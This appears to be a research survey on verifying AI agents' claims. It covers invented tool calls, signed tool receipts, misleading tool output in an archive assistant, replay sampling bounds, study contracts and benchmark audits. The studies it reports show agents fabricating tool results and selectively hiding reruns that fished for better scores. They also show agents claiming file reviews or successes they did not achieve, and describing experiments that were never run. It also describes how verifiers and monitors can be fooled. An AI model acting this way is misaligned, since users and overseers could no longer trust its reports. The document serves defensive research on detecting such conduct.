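Gurram measured invented tool calls in 33,583 recorded runs by 13 agents on calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. A run counted as fabricated if its final answer stated a result that only a tool could have supplied, even though no tool had returned anything. In the main comparison, which had 50 or 200 runs per model, the fabrication rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5% for GPT-4.1-nano, between 6.5% and 18% for eight others, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

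Much of this came from the harness, the program that ran the agents. A model could request a weather report and then, in the same response, write a final answer that included a temperature. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run without making the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs that had no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. A harness that stops the model after each request, or rejects an answer while a request is pending, would prevent many of these cases.

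The simulated tools probably did not cause the fabrication. In a separate pilot with four OpenAI models and 80 tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. But all 13 agents in the main comparison used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

An agent may also make the call, get nothing usable back, and make up a value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested this with eight kinds of failure in 16 domains. The most important factor was whether the tool signalled that it had failed. The paper also examined nine agent frameworks in production use and found that none specified what the model should do after a tool failure. Adding instructions to the prompt cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold.

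### How the evaluator changes the results

Gurram's study also shows how scoring agents can go wrong. The benchmark's reference answers described the tasks but did not contain the results. One reference, for instance, was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", with no temperature, so a simple word-matching test could pass any answer that mentioned Mumbai. Gurram replaced this test with a validator, a program that recomputes the correct tool output and then checks the calls, their arguments, any changes to the data and the values in the answer.

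Gurram also ran pairs of trials in which the harness left the first call alone or replaced one of its arguments with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London. The table compares three evaluators on the same records:

| Evaluator | Accuracy of Gemini-2.0-Flash | Change in error rate after one wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 63.4% | −3.2 points |
| Majority of three model judges | 29.4% | +2.5 points |
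| Validator | 5.6% | +22.0 points |

Gemini-2.0-Flash made no tool call in 94% of these runs, yet under word matching it scored as a fairly good agent and wrong arguments appeared to improve its results slightly. An earlier version of the analysis had credited it with "rejecting" 95% of the wrong arguments, when it had made hardly any calls to corrupt. After the evaluator changed, Gurram withdrew several claims, including one that a simple runtime monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools.

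The validator also has weaknesses. Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data. The validator disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 runs. Only one person reviewed these runs against the correct tool outputs, and that reviewer agreed with the validator on 16 and with the annotators on none. The fabrication rates also depend on the method. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the rate was 38.5% using Gurram's fixed rules, about 51% using the validator on the tasks it could check, and 65.5% using a model judge.

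In the wrong-argument trials, the agents' error rate rose from 26% to 71% when the altered call ran without an error. The tool returned correct data, but for the wrong city. A record of genuine calls therefore isn't enough, and a verifier also has to compare the arguments with the request. Liu's program for deciding when an agent may stop does this by requiring each result to match the entity, attribute and dates specified in the task.

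### How signed receipts work

A receipt is a record of a tool call that the agent can't forge. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the model only requests calls. A separate program, the runtime, carries them out and writes a receipt for each one, with the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. It then adds a signature:

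signature = HMAC(secret key, identifier | tool | input digest | output digest | time).

HMAC is a standard method for computing a short code from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a new message. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key.

In its answer, the model must label each claim as a tool result, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing was found, or an unsupported opinion, and give the identifier of any receipt that supports it. The verifier then looks up the receipts. If the agent says it found three emails from Alice, the receipt must exist, have a valid signature and record three results.

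Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones, in four languages:

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught only 45% of the errors and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but each type of error appeared equally often, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates in the table, about 87%.

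The planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Basu simulated invented calls by inserting identifiers that matched no receipt, which a lookup should always catch. A real agent might attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a citation and a log can each be valid but belong to a different claim, run or version of the source. Their receipts therefore link the exact claim to the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the steps that led to the claim.

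Basu's signature formula also has a gap. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the formula doesn't cover that number or the extracted facts. Someone who could edit stored receipts could change three results to five, and the signature would still be valid. The output digest would expose the change only if someone had kept the original output.

An ordinary log would have been enough to expose the invented calls in Gurram's study, because it would have contained no calls. Signatures become useful when records pass through other agents or organisations that might alter them. HMAC is awkward in that setting because the key that checks a signature can also create one, so every verifier could forge receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses public-key signatures. The runtime signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key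 that cannot create one. The program has no function for signing the model's own prose.

*Epistemic Guard* also arranges receipts in a Merkle tree, which combines their digests in pairs until one digest represents them all. With about a million receipts, 20 digests can prove that a given receipt belongs to the tree. If someone outside the system keeps a copy of the top digest, any later change to a receipt can be detected.

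A valid signature does not show that the content meets the user's requirements. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how agents hand work to one another, separately checks the signature and format of the handoff and whether the final decision satisfies each requirement.

### One lucky result among twenty

Suppose that the new wording of the payment reminders makes no difference at all. Each batch still has a 5% chance of a *p*-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for a "significant" result. The chance that all 20 independent batches stay above the threshold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So

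P(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An agent that runs all 20 and reports the best one will therefore usually have a "significant" finding. If it reports batch 13, with *p* = 0.03, the call is real, the agent has copied the number correctly, the receipt is valid, and a replay gives the same answer. The report misleads only by implying that batch 13 was the only test.

A verifier with all 20 receipts can correct for this. If the wording has no effect, the smallest of 20 *p*-values will be 0.03 or lower about 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰), so the result is unremarkable. Requiring *p* < 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20) for each batch lowers the chance of any false finding to about 5%.

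It is hard to verify that an agent's list of tool calls is complete. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) can confirm that a call took place by checking only the log entries that the claim cites, but it has to search all the recorded calls to confirm that an agent never used a tool. It also has to do this for implicit claims such as "I ran no other tests." Basu's runtime makes one receipt for every call, so receipts that the answer never mentions are easy to spot. But Basu's benchmark contained no cases of selective reporting, so it doesn't show how well the system would detect them. Agents also make many calls that they have no reason to mention, so a verifier has to distinguish a discarded experiment from an abandoned search.

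Counting receipts can also miss tests. Basu's list covers only the current session, so someone could start 20 sessions, run one batch in each and keep the session with the best result. If the agent can run its own programs, a single call could test all 20 batches and print only the smallest *p*-value. The receipt's input digest would match that program, but the verifier would have to obtain the program and read it to find the other 19 tests. A plan that fixes the test in advance avoids some of this checking, and a later section describes a system that uses one.

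### What a clean sample of replays shows

Replaying every call can be expensive, so a verifier may replay only a random sample. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives a bound on what a clean sample can miss. Let *p* now stand for the share of all cases in which a replay would fail. The chance that *n* independent random replays all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small probability α and solving for *p* gives the bound

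*p* ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*), with confidence 1 − α.

With 59 clean replays and α = 0.05, the upper bound on the share of bad cases is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or about 5%. If 5% or more of the cases were bad, a sample of 59 would contain no bad cases less than 5% of the time.

The theorem requires the verifier to draw cases independently and at random from the population it wants to judge. The verifier should choose which calls to replay after the run, because an agent that knows the selection in advance can be careful with those calls alone. The system must also stay the same, because if someone replaces the model in April, 59 clean replays from March are not evidence about the new one.

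The bound also does not rule out rare failures. If one call in a thousand has a false result, a random sample of 59 calls will contain no false results 94% of the time. When a report depends on a few calls, it makes more sense to replay all of those and sample the rest.

Zhou's own purpose is to detect an agent that secretly runs a different model from the one it declares. This is harder than replaying a stateless tool, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at its most deterministic setting. Zhou had nine models repeat their answers, and the share of characters that matched ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. A replay therefore passes if the two texts are similar enough, even if they aren't equally correct. For example, "accuracy was 94%" and "accuracy was 80%" report different results but match in most of their characters.

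For prose, Zhou suggests a threshold of 10% matching characters. The reported average similarity between models from different providers is 11.4%, although Zhou describes it as well below the threshold. Many substituted models could therefore pass. The bound would still be mathematically correct, but it would only limit how often the similarity between the two models' texts falls below a very low threshold.

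A stateless tool avoids this problem because the replayed output has to match exactly. The verifier still needs the right input. In Zhou's design, whoever sends an agent its input signs a digest of it, so the agent can't later produce a different input that makes its output look right. But if one agent in a chain can't be replayed, a verifier can check only that the later agents processed their inputs correctly, not that those inputs were correct.

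### A valid receipt for wrong data

Basu concedes that a receipt is still valid if the tool returns incorrect data. In Basu's benchmark, 98.7% of the claims in "fully verified" responses were correct, and most of the remaining errors came from the tools' own output. The share of correct claims depends on how reliable the tools are. An attacker who controls a tool could fill a "fully verified" answer with false information.

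Replay doesn't help either. If the company's archive had mixed up the two wordings in batch 13, `compare(13)` would return the same misleading figure every time, and all 59 replays in a sample could match the original results even if those results contained similar mistakes. For important claims, Basu recommends checking an independent source, such as a second financial service when an agent reports a share price. This works only if the second source doesn't get its data from the first.

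## An archive search tool that misreported its own coverage

A tool can hold correct data, process it correctly and still mislead an agent, because the agent sees only the text the tool prints. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies this problem in a research assistant for the Pilsudski Institute that searches 17,807 digitised documents. The institute, founded in New York by Polish exiles and Polish Americans, holds about a million documents.

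Suppose a user asks how many documents in the digital archive are dated 1920. The answer is 4,772, but the assistant's search tool fetched at most 20 documents per search, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". The same undercount could happen for 90 different years.

Jeffries uses the term "formatter" for the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for a model. The search worked as its programmers intended, but the formatter counted what the search had fetched and did not mention the limit.

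### Why neither the producer nor the verifier could know

The agent that writes the answer can't see the database or the code that contains the limit. A verifier that compares the answer with the tool's output works from the same text and finds the number 20 in both. A signed receipt would be valid, since the tool did return 20 results. The formatter is therefore part of the trusted base. A later section covers how to decide which tools to admit as evidence.

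*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. In this case, the tool would print the same text for an archive with exactly 20 documents from 1920 and for one with 4,772. A verifier that reads only this text must therefore give the same verdict on the claim "the archive has 20 documents from 1920" for both archives. Accepting the claim would be wrong for the larger archive, and rejecting it as false would be wrong for the smaller one. A more capable model or a fresh context doesn't help, because neither adds information about which archive is real.

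The verifier can still label the claim "unsupported" and ask for another search. A careful reader could notice that "Found 20" leaves open whether there are more. Other outputs in the same system lacked even this clue.

### Four defects in the printed text

Jeffries found four types of defect, and paired each misleading text with a repaired one:

| Defect | What the tool did | Original text | Repaired text |
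|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Searched the first million characters of a longer transcript | "Searched the FULL text" | States the limit and tells the agent not to report the term as absent |
| Completeness | Fetched 20 of 4,772 matches | "Found 20 document(s)" | "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" |
| Uncertainty | Estimated a page number | "page 8 of 14" | "ESTIMATED page 8 of 14", with advice to check before citing it |
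| Provenance | Returned a document number | "Document [1064]" | "Document [doc:1064]" |

The scope defect affected searches within a single document. The tool mentioned the million-character limit when it found a match in a long document, but not when it found nothing, which is when the limit matters most. Fourteen documents had transcripts over the limit, and seven of them contained words that first appeared beyond it, in one case only 72 characters beyond.

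The tool estimated a match's page number from its position in the text, so it would place a match halfway through a 14-page document near page 7 or 8. A code reviewer noticed before release that the word "estimated" was missing, and Jeffries recreated the defect for the experiment.

The provenance defect, which concerns where a number comes from, had already caused an error. The archive numbers its documents and page scans separately, and all but two of the document numbers are also scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent that passes a document number to the scan viewer therefore gets an image of the wrong item and no error message. The assistant had cited a document number as a scan number, which gave a user a plausible reference to the wrong item.

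### The same result in two wordings

To measure the effect of the wording, Jeffries built 40 cases, ten for each defect. In each case the question and the tool's result stayed the same, and only the text describing the result changed. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every case five times with each wording.

Before the final runs, Jeffries listed the claims that the database contradicted or the evidence couldn't support. An answer that made one of them without qualification counted as an overclaim. Two models graded the answers and agreed on 96% of them, and a person settled the rest. Jeffries had used eight of the cases to refine the grading instructions, so the main results come from the other 32:

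| Defect | Overclaims with original text | Overclaims with repaired text | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% | 92 (80 to 100) |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% | 62 (46 to 78) |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% | 80 (73 to 87) |
| Provenance | 100% | 94% | 6 (2 to 11) |

All the cases come from one system, and Jeffries chose them because they contained known defects. The percentages describe how agents respond to these defects, not how common the defects are in tools.

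The 62% probably understates how often the original text would mislead a user, because the grading rules forbade claims about the whole archive but allowed "the search found 20 documents". That sentence is true, but a user who asked how many documents the archive has will still wrongly conclude that it has 20.

In the scope comparison, the original text also told the agent that it could report the term as absent from the transcript, and the repaired text told it not to. The 92-point difference could therefore come from disclosing the limit, reversing the instruction, or both. Jeffries acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these effects. A third version that stated the limit but gave no advice would help separate them.

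Some of the remaining errors about page numbers came from an incomplete repair. The same line of output also gave a page number for the larger archival unit containing the document. The tool had derived this number from the same estimate, and agents sometimes presented it as definite.

### Supported by the output but not correct

Jeffries then tested verifiers on fixed answers, writing one false answer for each case, such as that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920 and the search had returned all of them. Three models judged whether the tool's output supported every claim. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, there were 30 false answers with three verdicts each. The models accepted the answers in all 90 verdicts with the original text and rejected them in all 90 with the repaired text. For provenance, acceptances fell only from 18 of 30 to 14.

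The rejections are unsurprising, because the repaired text usually included the fact that contradicted the answer. The acceptances are more worrying, because every verifier accepted an answer claiming that no other documents existed, although "Found 20" doesn't imply that. For the same three defects, verifiers given the original text also accepted between 92% and 95% of the overclaims that agents had written themselves, even though each verifier came from a different company than the agent.

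An answer is supported if the evidence backs it, and correct if it is true. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same distinction formally: an answer that faithfully repeats a wrong temperature reading is grounded in the evidence but false. To see which of the two the verifiers were judging, Jeffries took 46 overclaims about scope and completeness and varied both the question and the evidence. Two verifiers judged each answer in each condition:

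| Question | False answers accepted with tool output only | False answers accepted with missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is it correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

False acceptance reached zero only when the verifiers were given the facts and asked about correctness. Asking about correctness alone made no difference because they still lacked the facts. Giving them the facts but asking about support helped only partly, since a verifier can reasonably treat that as a question about what the agent saw.

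Wording the question is easy, but the designer must also give the verifier a source of facts other than the printed text, for example by letting it count the matching records in the database. Jeffries supplied exactly the facts that each case required, whereas a verifier in actual use would have to suspect a missing limit before looking for one.

An independent experiment found a similar weakness in checks that use ordinary code. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents real files and databases and made some tool calls fail. When a tool returned partial data as if it were complete, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access. One agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

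Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that compared the figures in an answer with the tool outputs and recalculated totals where possible. Across all types of failure, it reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, the rate fell only to 32.1%, and a version that used just the code checks did not reduce it, because a total computed from half the rows still matches those rows. Telling the agents never to fabricate didn't help with partial data either, because they hadn't detected that anything was missing.

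### Why identifiers need validation

In the provenance cases, the user asked for a scan number, but the tool's output contained only a document number and a link to the archive. The correct answer was that no scan number was available. With the repaired text, only 7 of 120 answers were correct, and most presented the document number as a scan number even though it was labeled "doc:".

Jeffries concludes that identifiers need types or validation, not just clearer text. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because this repair was much weaker than the other three, which stated the problem outright. It only added a short label. A sentence such as "this output contains no scan number" might have worked better.

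A stronger reason to enforce the distinction in code is that the scan viewer accepts a document number and returns an unrelated image. If the viewer accepted only identifiers beginning with "scan:", "doc:1064" would cause an error. An agent could still copy the bare number and put "scan:" in front of it. To catch that, the archive could use numbers that don't overlap, or the viewer could require both numbers and check that the scan belongs to the document. Neither measure covers a number that the agent only mentions in its answer, but a program could check that every scan number in the answer appeared as a scan number in some tool result.

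*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) measured how much such enforcement can help. The researchers sent deliberately altered requests to commercial data services from 27 vendors. In one people search, the job level "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned none and gave no error. When a tool's schema (the machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts) stated the rule that a request broke, all 111 requests produced an error. When only the written description stated the rule, 44 of 61 requests failed silently.

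The first of these figures is nearly true by construction, because 110 of the 111 errors came from a program that checks requests against the schema. That program belongs to Monid, the company that Li and colleagues are affiliated with and used to reach the services. Their test of how models behave is more informative. Twelve models failed in all 88 attempts when the description of one argument gave a single example of a permitted value, and in none of 89 attempts when the schema listed the permitted values.

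A list of permitted values wouldn't solve the archive's problem, though, as long as nearly every document number is also a permitted scan number. The tools in Gurram's experiment accepted another patient's identifier for the same reason.

### Whether more tool calls would help

Jeffries gave each agent one tool result and one chance to answer. The agents also lacked the assistant's usual instructions, which include warnings about some of these defects. An agent in normal use could search again, so its error rate might be lower.

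Agents can sometimes recover from missing tool output if the answer is available elsewhere. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults. The agent's harness cut long tool results at a fixed length. In one experiment, the researchers made the cut remove the list that named the faulty process. The agent still identified the process in all 15 runs by using other tables, but it needed 43% more tool calls. On a recording from a real deployment, the cut removed all the relevant records and the agent had no obvious other way to find the answer. It failed in all five runs. With the cut repaired, it succeeded in three of six, but these are too few runs to settle how much the cut mattered.

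An agent also has to suspect that something is missing. The agents in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment could take up to 20 steps, but when a tool returned partial or corrupted data, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined production logs from several coding agents and found no case in which an agent requested the second part of a long result. Li and colleagues found that agents tried another value after only 11 of 94 misleading empty results, and none of those attempts recovered the data.

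A visible gap is much less dangerous. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, agents under the main prompt answered dishonestly in 3.5% of cases when the output broke off before the requested value, but in 45.3% when the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

### Auditing the formatters

The people who maintain a tool can read its code, so they can look for misleading output directly. Jeffries wrote a prompt that asks a coding agent to list every formatter in a program and compare what each one prints with what the code did. The agent looks for unstated search limits, shortened lists, unmarked estimates and ambiguous identifiers. It reports the file, the line and the wrong conclusion a reader would draw, but changes nothing.

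Jeffries gave the prompt and an old version of the archive's code to two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each found both defects still present in that version. Together they reported twelve more, including a search that retrieved five results but showed three. Other models tried to refute the new findings but confirmed them in substance, and a person reviewed some.

Running the prompt also revealed defects in two well-known open-source agent systems. In OpenClaw, a tool for fetching attachments searched only recent messages and reported older ones as not found. In Hermes, a file search cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. An OpenClaw maintainer accepted Jeffries's fix, but the Hermes fix was still awaiting a decision when Jeffries wrote the paper.

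These results show that an audit can find real defects with little effort, but not how many it misses or how often it raises a false alarm. Jeffries wrote the prompt after learning what was wrong with the archive's tools, so the findings in the other two systems are the better test.

Reading the formatter isn't always enough to find what a tool leaves out. The archive's keyword search never passed the total number of matches to its formatter, so rewording the output alone could not have supplied it. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 scientific tools and confirmed silent failures in 91 of 198 test cases, which were designed around suspected problems. It traced 52 failures to the interfaces that the databases offer to other programs, and 25 to the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. One database's website showed how likely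 each peptide was to kill microbes, but its interface for programs left those figures out, so an auditor who read only the connecting code could not discover that they existed.

Text can also disappear after the formatter has finished. The harness that Sehgal and colleagues studied shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before they reached the model. In those shortened results, one field reached the model 99.3% of the time and another only 4.7% of the time, because it came later in the text. An audit therefore has to compare the tool's output with what entered the model's context.

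## Research agents held to a study plan approved in advance

Even with accurate tools, a research agent makes many decisions that its report may not mention, such as how often to repeat an experiment and which result to keep. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models used this freedom. The research organisation Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen, and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

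Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which let chance raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own at all. This is the same kind of selective reporting as in the payment-reminder example, but in real experiments.

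Other reports misdescribe the work itself. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers. A model graded the 135 submissions, using integrity criteria that included whether the reported values came from recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026). Only 21 met all the integrity criteria. Some of the others described experiments that were never run, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

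A paper failed if it missed even one criterion, so the 114 that failed were not all fabricated. Claude Opus 5.5 met about 90% of the integrity criteria, but only 4 of its 15 papers met them all. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 papers meeting them all, but it was also the grader. Given the evidence that models favor their own output, the ranking would be more convincing with a grader from another company.

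Agents also misreport simpler work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review sets of files. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs they misreported as in runs where they covered every file.

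Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much less dishonesty. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each question. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the logs and code showed no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. The agents were worse at following plans. One set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

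Outsiders often can't check what happened during a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems. Twenty of them (83%) released code, but only nine (38%) released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Sixteen (67%) disclosed how they selected results, though this figure is less certain. When a second person labelled ten systems from their abstracts, the two labellers agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials but only 60% of the labels for disclosure of result selection.

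### Two reports with the same text

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new method detects pneumonia in X-rays better than its current one. Training involves chance, so the approved plan requires 12 training runs of each method, using random seeds 1 to 12. (A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run.) The agent's report reads:

> We trained each method with twelve random seeds. The new method averaged 84% accuracy and the old one 82%.

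In the approved version of the study, the agent used seeds 1 to 12 and averaged the results. In the changed version, seeds 3 and 8 gave the new method only 70%. The agent replaced them with seeds 13 and 14, which both gave 84%, the average of the other ten. Both versions lead to exactly the same report, and every sentence in it is true. But over the planned seeds, the new method averaged

(10 × 84% + 2 × 70%) / 12 ≈ 81.7%,

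which is slightly worse than the old one.

As with the archive tool's "Found 20 document(s)", a reader who has only the text must treat the changed study and the approved one alike. If the reader accepts the report with probability *q*, they wrongly accept the changed study with probability *q* and wrongly reject the approved one with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates always add up to 1, as they would if the reader decided by tossing a coin.

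Automated reviewers are improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best models detected about 30% of the errors in test papers on policy evaluation in early 2025, and that one model reached 99% in July 2026 on papers with a single error. But these gains don't help when the two texts are identical.

A complete log would show seeds 13 and 14, but the reader would also need to know whether the plan allowed the agent to replace seeds. Waks and Glocker (2026) make this point in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* with a study that lacks a particular file. The study's claim is inadmissible if the approved plan required the file, but may be fine if the file was optional. The verifier therefore needs both the record of what happened and the approved plan.

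### What the study contract fixes

Waks and Glocker propose a study contract, which states the approved plan in a form that a program can compare with the record. The verification contract in Sion and April's framework lists what a finished program must do, while a study contract also covers how the agent does the work. Version *v* of the contract has eight parts:

*C*ᵥ = (*Q*, *D*, *A*, *M*, *R*, *O*, *H*, Π)

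| Part | In the X-ray study |
|---|---|
| *Q*: question and scope of the claim | Is the new method more accurate on this hospital's X-rays? |
| *D*: data | The exact set of X-rays, and which ones are for testing |
| *A*: arms, the things compared | The old and new methods |
| *M*: metrics and decision rules | Average accuracy; the new method wins if it leads by at least one point |
| *R*: expected runs | Seeds 1 to 12 for each method, 24 runs in all |
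| *O*: required evidence | A results file for every run |
| *H*: approvals | Who approved this version |
| Π: permitted adaptations | The agent may retry a crashed run with the same seed |

The agent can read the contract, propose changes and carry out the work, but it can't approve anything. A person has to approve the contract through a separate channel that confirms their identity, and a "yes" in the chat doesn't count. The same applies to waiving a requirement, authorising the use of data and releasing the final report. Any later edit invalidates the approval.

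To detect such edits, the system stores digests of the approved plan and of the software that turns it into instructions for each run. The digests can't show whether the software translated the plan correctly or which changes matter scientifically. For example, batch size (the number of examples a model processes at once during training) looks like an engineering setting, but changing it can affect the results, so the contract has to state whether the agent may change it.

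Like the spam filter's log, the record of what happened has to come from outside the agent's reach. In the X-ray study, it would include which runs started, crashed or finished, their settings and the files they produced. Waks and Glocker assume a protected path for collecting these records, so the path is part of the trusted base.

### How a result is admitted or refused

A program first compares the record with the contract. All 24 planned runs must appear, including those that failed, and a retry counts as another attempt at the same run. The contract must state beforehand how to treat missing results, so if only 20 runs succeed, the program follows that rule rather than automatically dividing by 24. In the changed X-ray study, the reported average leaves out two planned runs and includes two unplanned ones, so the program would reject the claim.

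The program then checks whether the evidence supports a claim of that scope. Each requirement specifies whether a program or a person decides if the study meets it, and whether anyone may waive it. Some waivers narrow the claim. For example, waiving the requirement for data from a second hospital might narrow "more accurate across hospitals" to "more accurate on this hospital's X-rays". Finally, a person decides whether to release the report.

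Waks and Glocker have built only part of this. The prototype can handle some retries automatically, but not more general adaptations such as stopping a study early. The final approval step is a prototype and doesn't yet block the release of reports in ordinary use.

### Eight planted faults and three routes nobody tested

Waks and Glocker tested which faults a reviewer could find without the contract. They made eight pairs of study packages, each with a sound version and one with a planted fault. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic examined every package separately, and could call it faulty, call it sound or abstain.

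| Planted fault | Models that flagged it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Digests of the approved and executed plans disagree | 18 |
| The compared methods had unequal budgets | 17 |
| The claim goes beyond the evidence | 17 |
| Files needed to reconstruct the study are missing | 17 |
| The work differs materially from the approved work | 16 |
| The digest of a results file is wrong | 16 |
| The package doesn't say how the data were split | 2 |
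| A required results file is missing | 1 |

The models easily found faults that left a contradiction in the package. They rarely flagged the last two, where a reviewer would have to know what should have been there. But no model called a faulty package sound. Of 144 judgments on faulty packages, 104 flagged a fault, 32 were abstentions and 8 failed for technical reasons. The models abstained in 63 of 144 judgments on sound packages, so someone else would still have to review many packages.

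A program with the contract blocked all eight faulty packages and no sound ones. This was nearly guaranteed, because it applied to each pair a rule written for that pair's fault. The models, in contrast, were told that missing evidence was not itself evidence of a defect, which partly explains the last two rows. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of having the contract from the effect of having the right rule. They propose giving models and programs the same information, but have not yet done so.

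Waks and Glocker also report an audit of 14 unauthorised actions through different entry points to the prototype. The system refused 11. The audit did not reach the other three, which went through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The audit therefore does not cover a route that an agent is likely to use, and Waks and Glocker count it as not passed. A separate audit of run counting passed, but it covered only four planned runs and two retries.

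### Four checks on a recorded score

Benchmarks have something that open research lacks, namely a grader and usually a reference answer. This makes other checks possible even without a study contract. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, use them to audit recorded scores after a run, leaving the scores themselves unchanged. One of their examples is a task on genetic variants for which GPT-5.6 Sol had received full marks. The audit has four steps:

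1. **Rerun the grader** on the saved output. The answer again received full marks.
2. **Trace the values in the answer** to the output of commands the agent ran, the material it read or the text it typed. The correct value appeared in the prompt, but the task required the agent to compute it, so the run failed this check.
3. **Compare the agent's claim of completion** with the regraded result. The agent had claimed success, which was consistent with its marks.
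4. **Repeat the run** five times. The scores were 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the result was unstable.

Models help label some of the evidence by majority vote, but fixed rules determine every verdict. Sediqin and colleagues applied the audit to five agents on each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks.

| Result | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
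|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes that became failures on regrading | 36 of 102 | 16 of 172 |
| Recorded failures that became passes on regrading | 8 of 216 | 0 of 148 |
| Runs with copied or untraceable answers, by agent | 10% to 51% | 5% to 12% |
| Confirmed false claims of success, by agent | 17 to 55 in 97 tasks | 5 to 32 in 64 tasks |
| Tasks whose result changed category over five runs, by agent | 18% to 46% | 27% to 42% |
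| Recorded passes that cleared all four checks | 19 of 84 | 76 of 180 |

The last row counts only tasks that the agents repeated, so its totals differ from those in the first row. It also counts a pass as a failure if nobody could regrade it. Excluding those passes, the figure for Agents' Last Exam is 19 of 74.

A changed grade does not show which grade was right. Sediqin and colleagues got the same result each time they reran a grader on the same output, but that shows only that the regrading is consistent. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, warns that regrading with a newer version of the grader is a new measurement. In one case, a faulty check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without any error message. In another, a general-purpose agent seemed to trail a specialised one by 13 points because the system had stored about half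 of its runs as failures without grading them. The audit should therefore start by recording the grader's version and confirming that the original run was graded.

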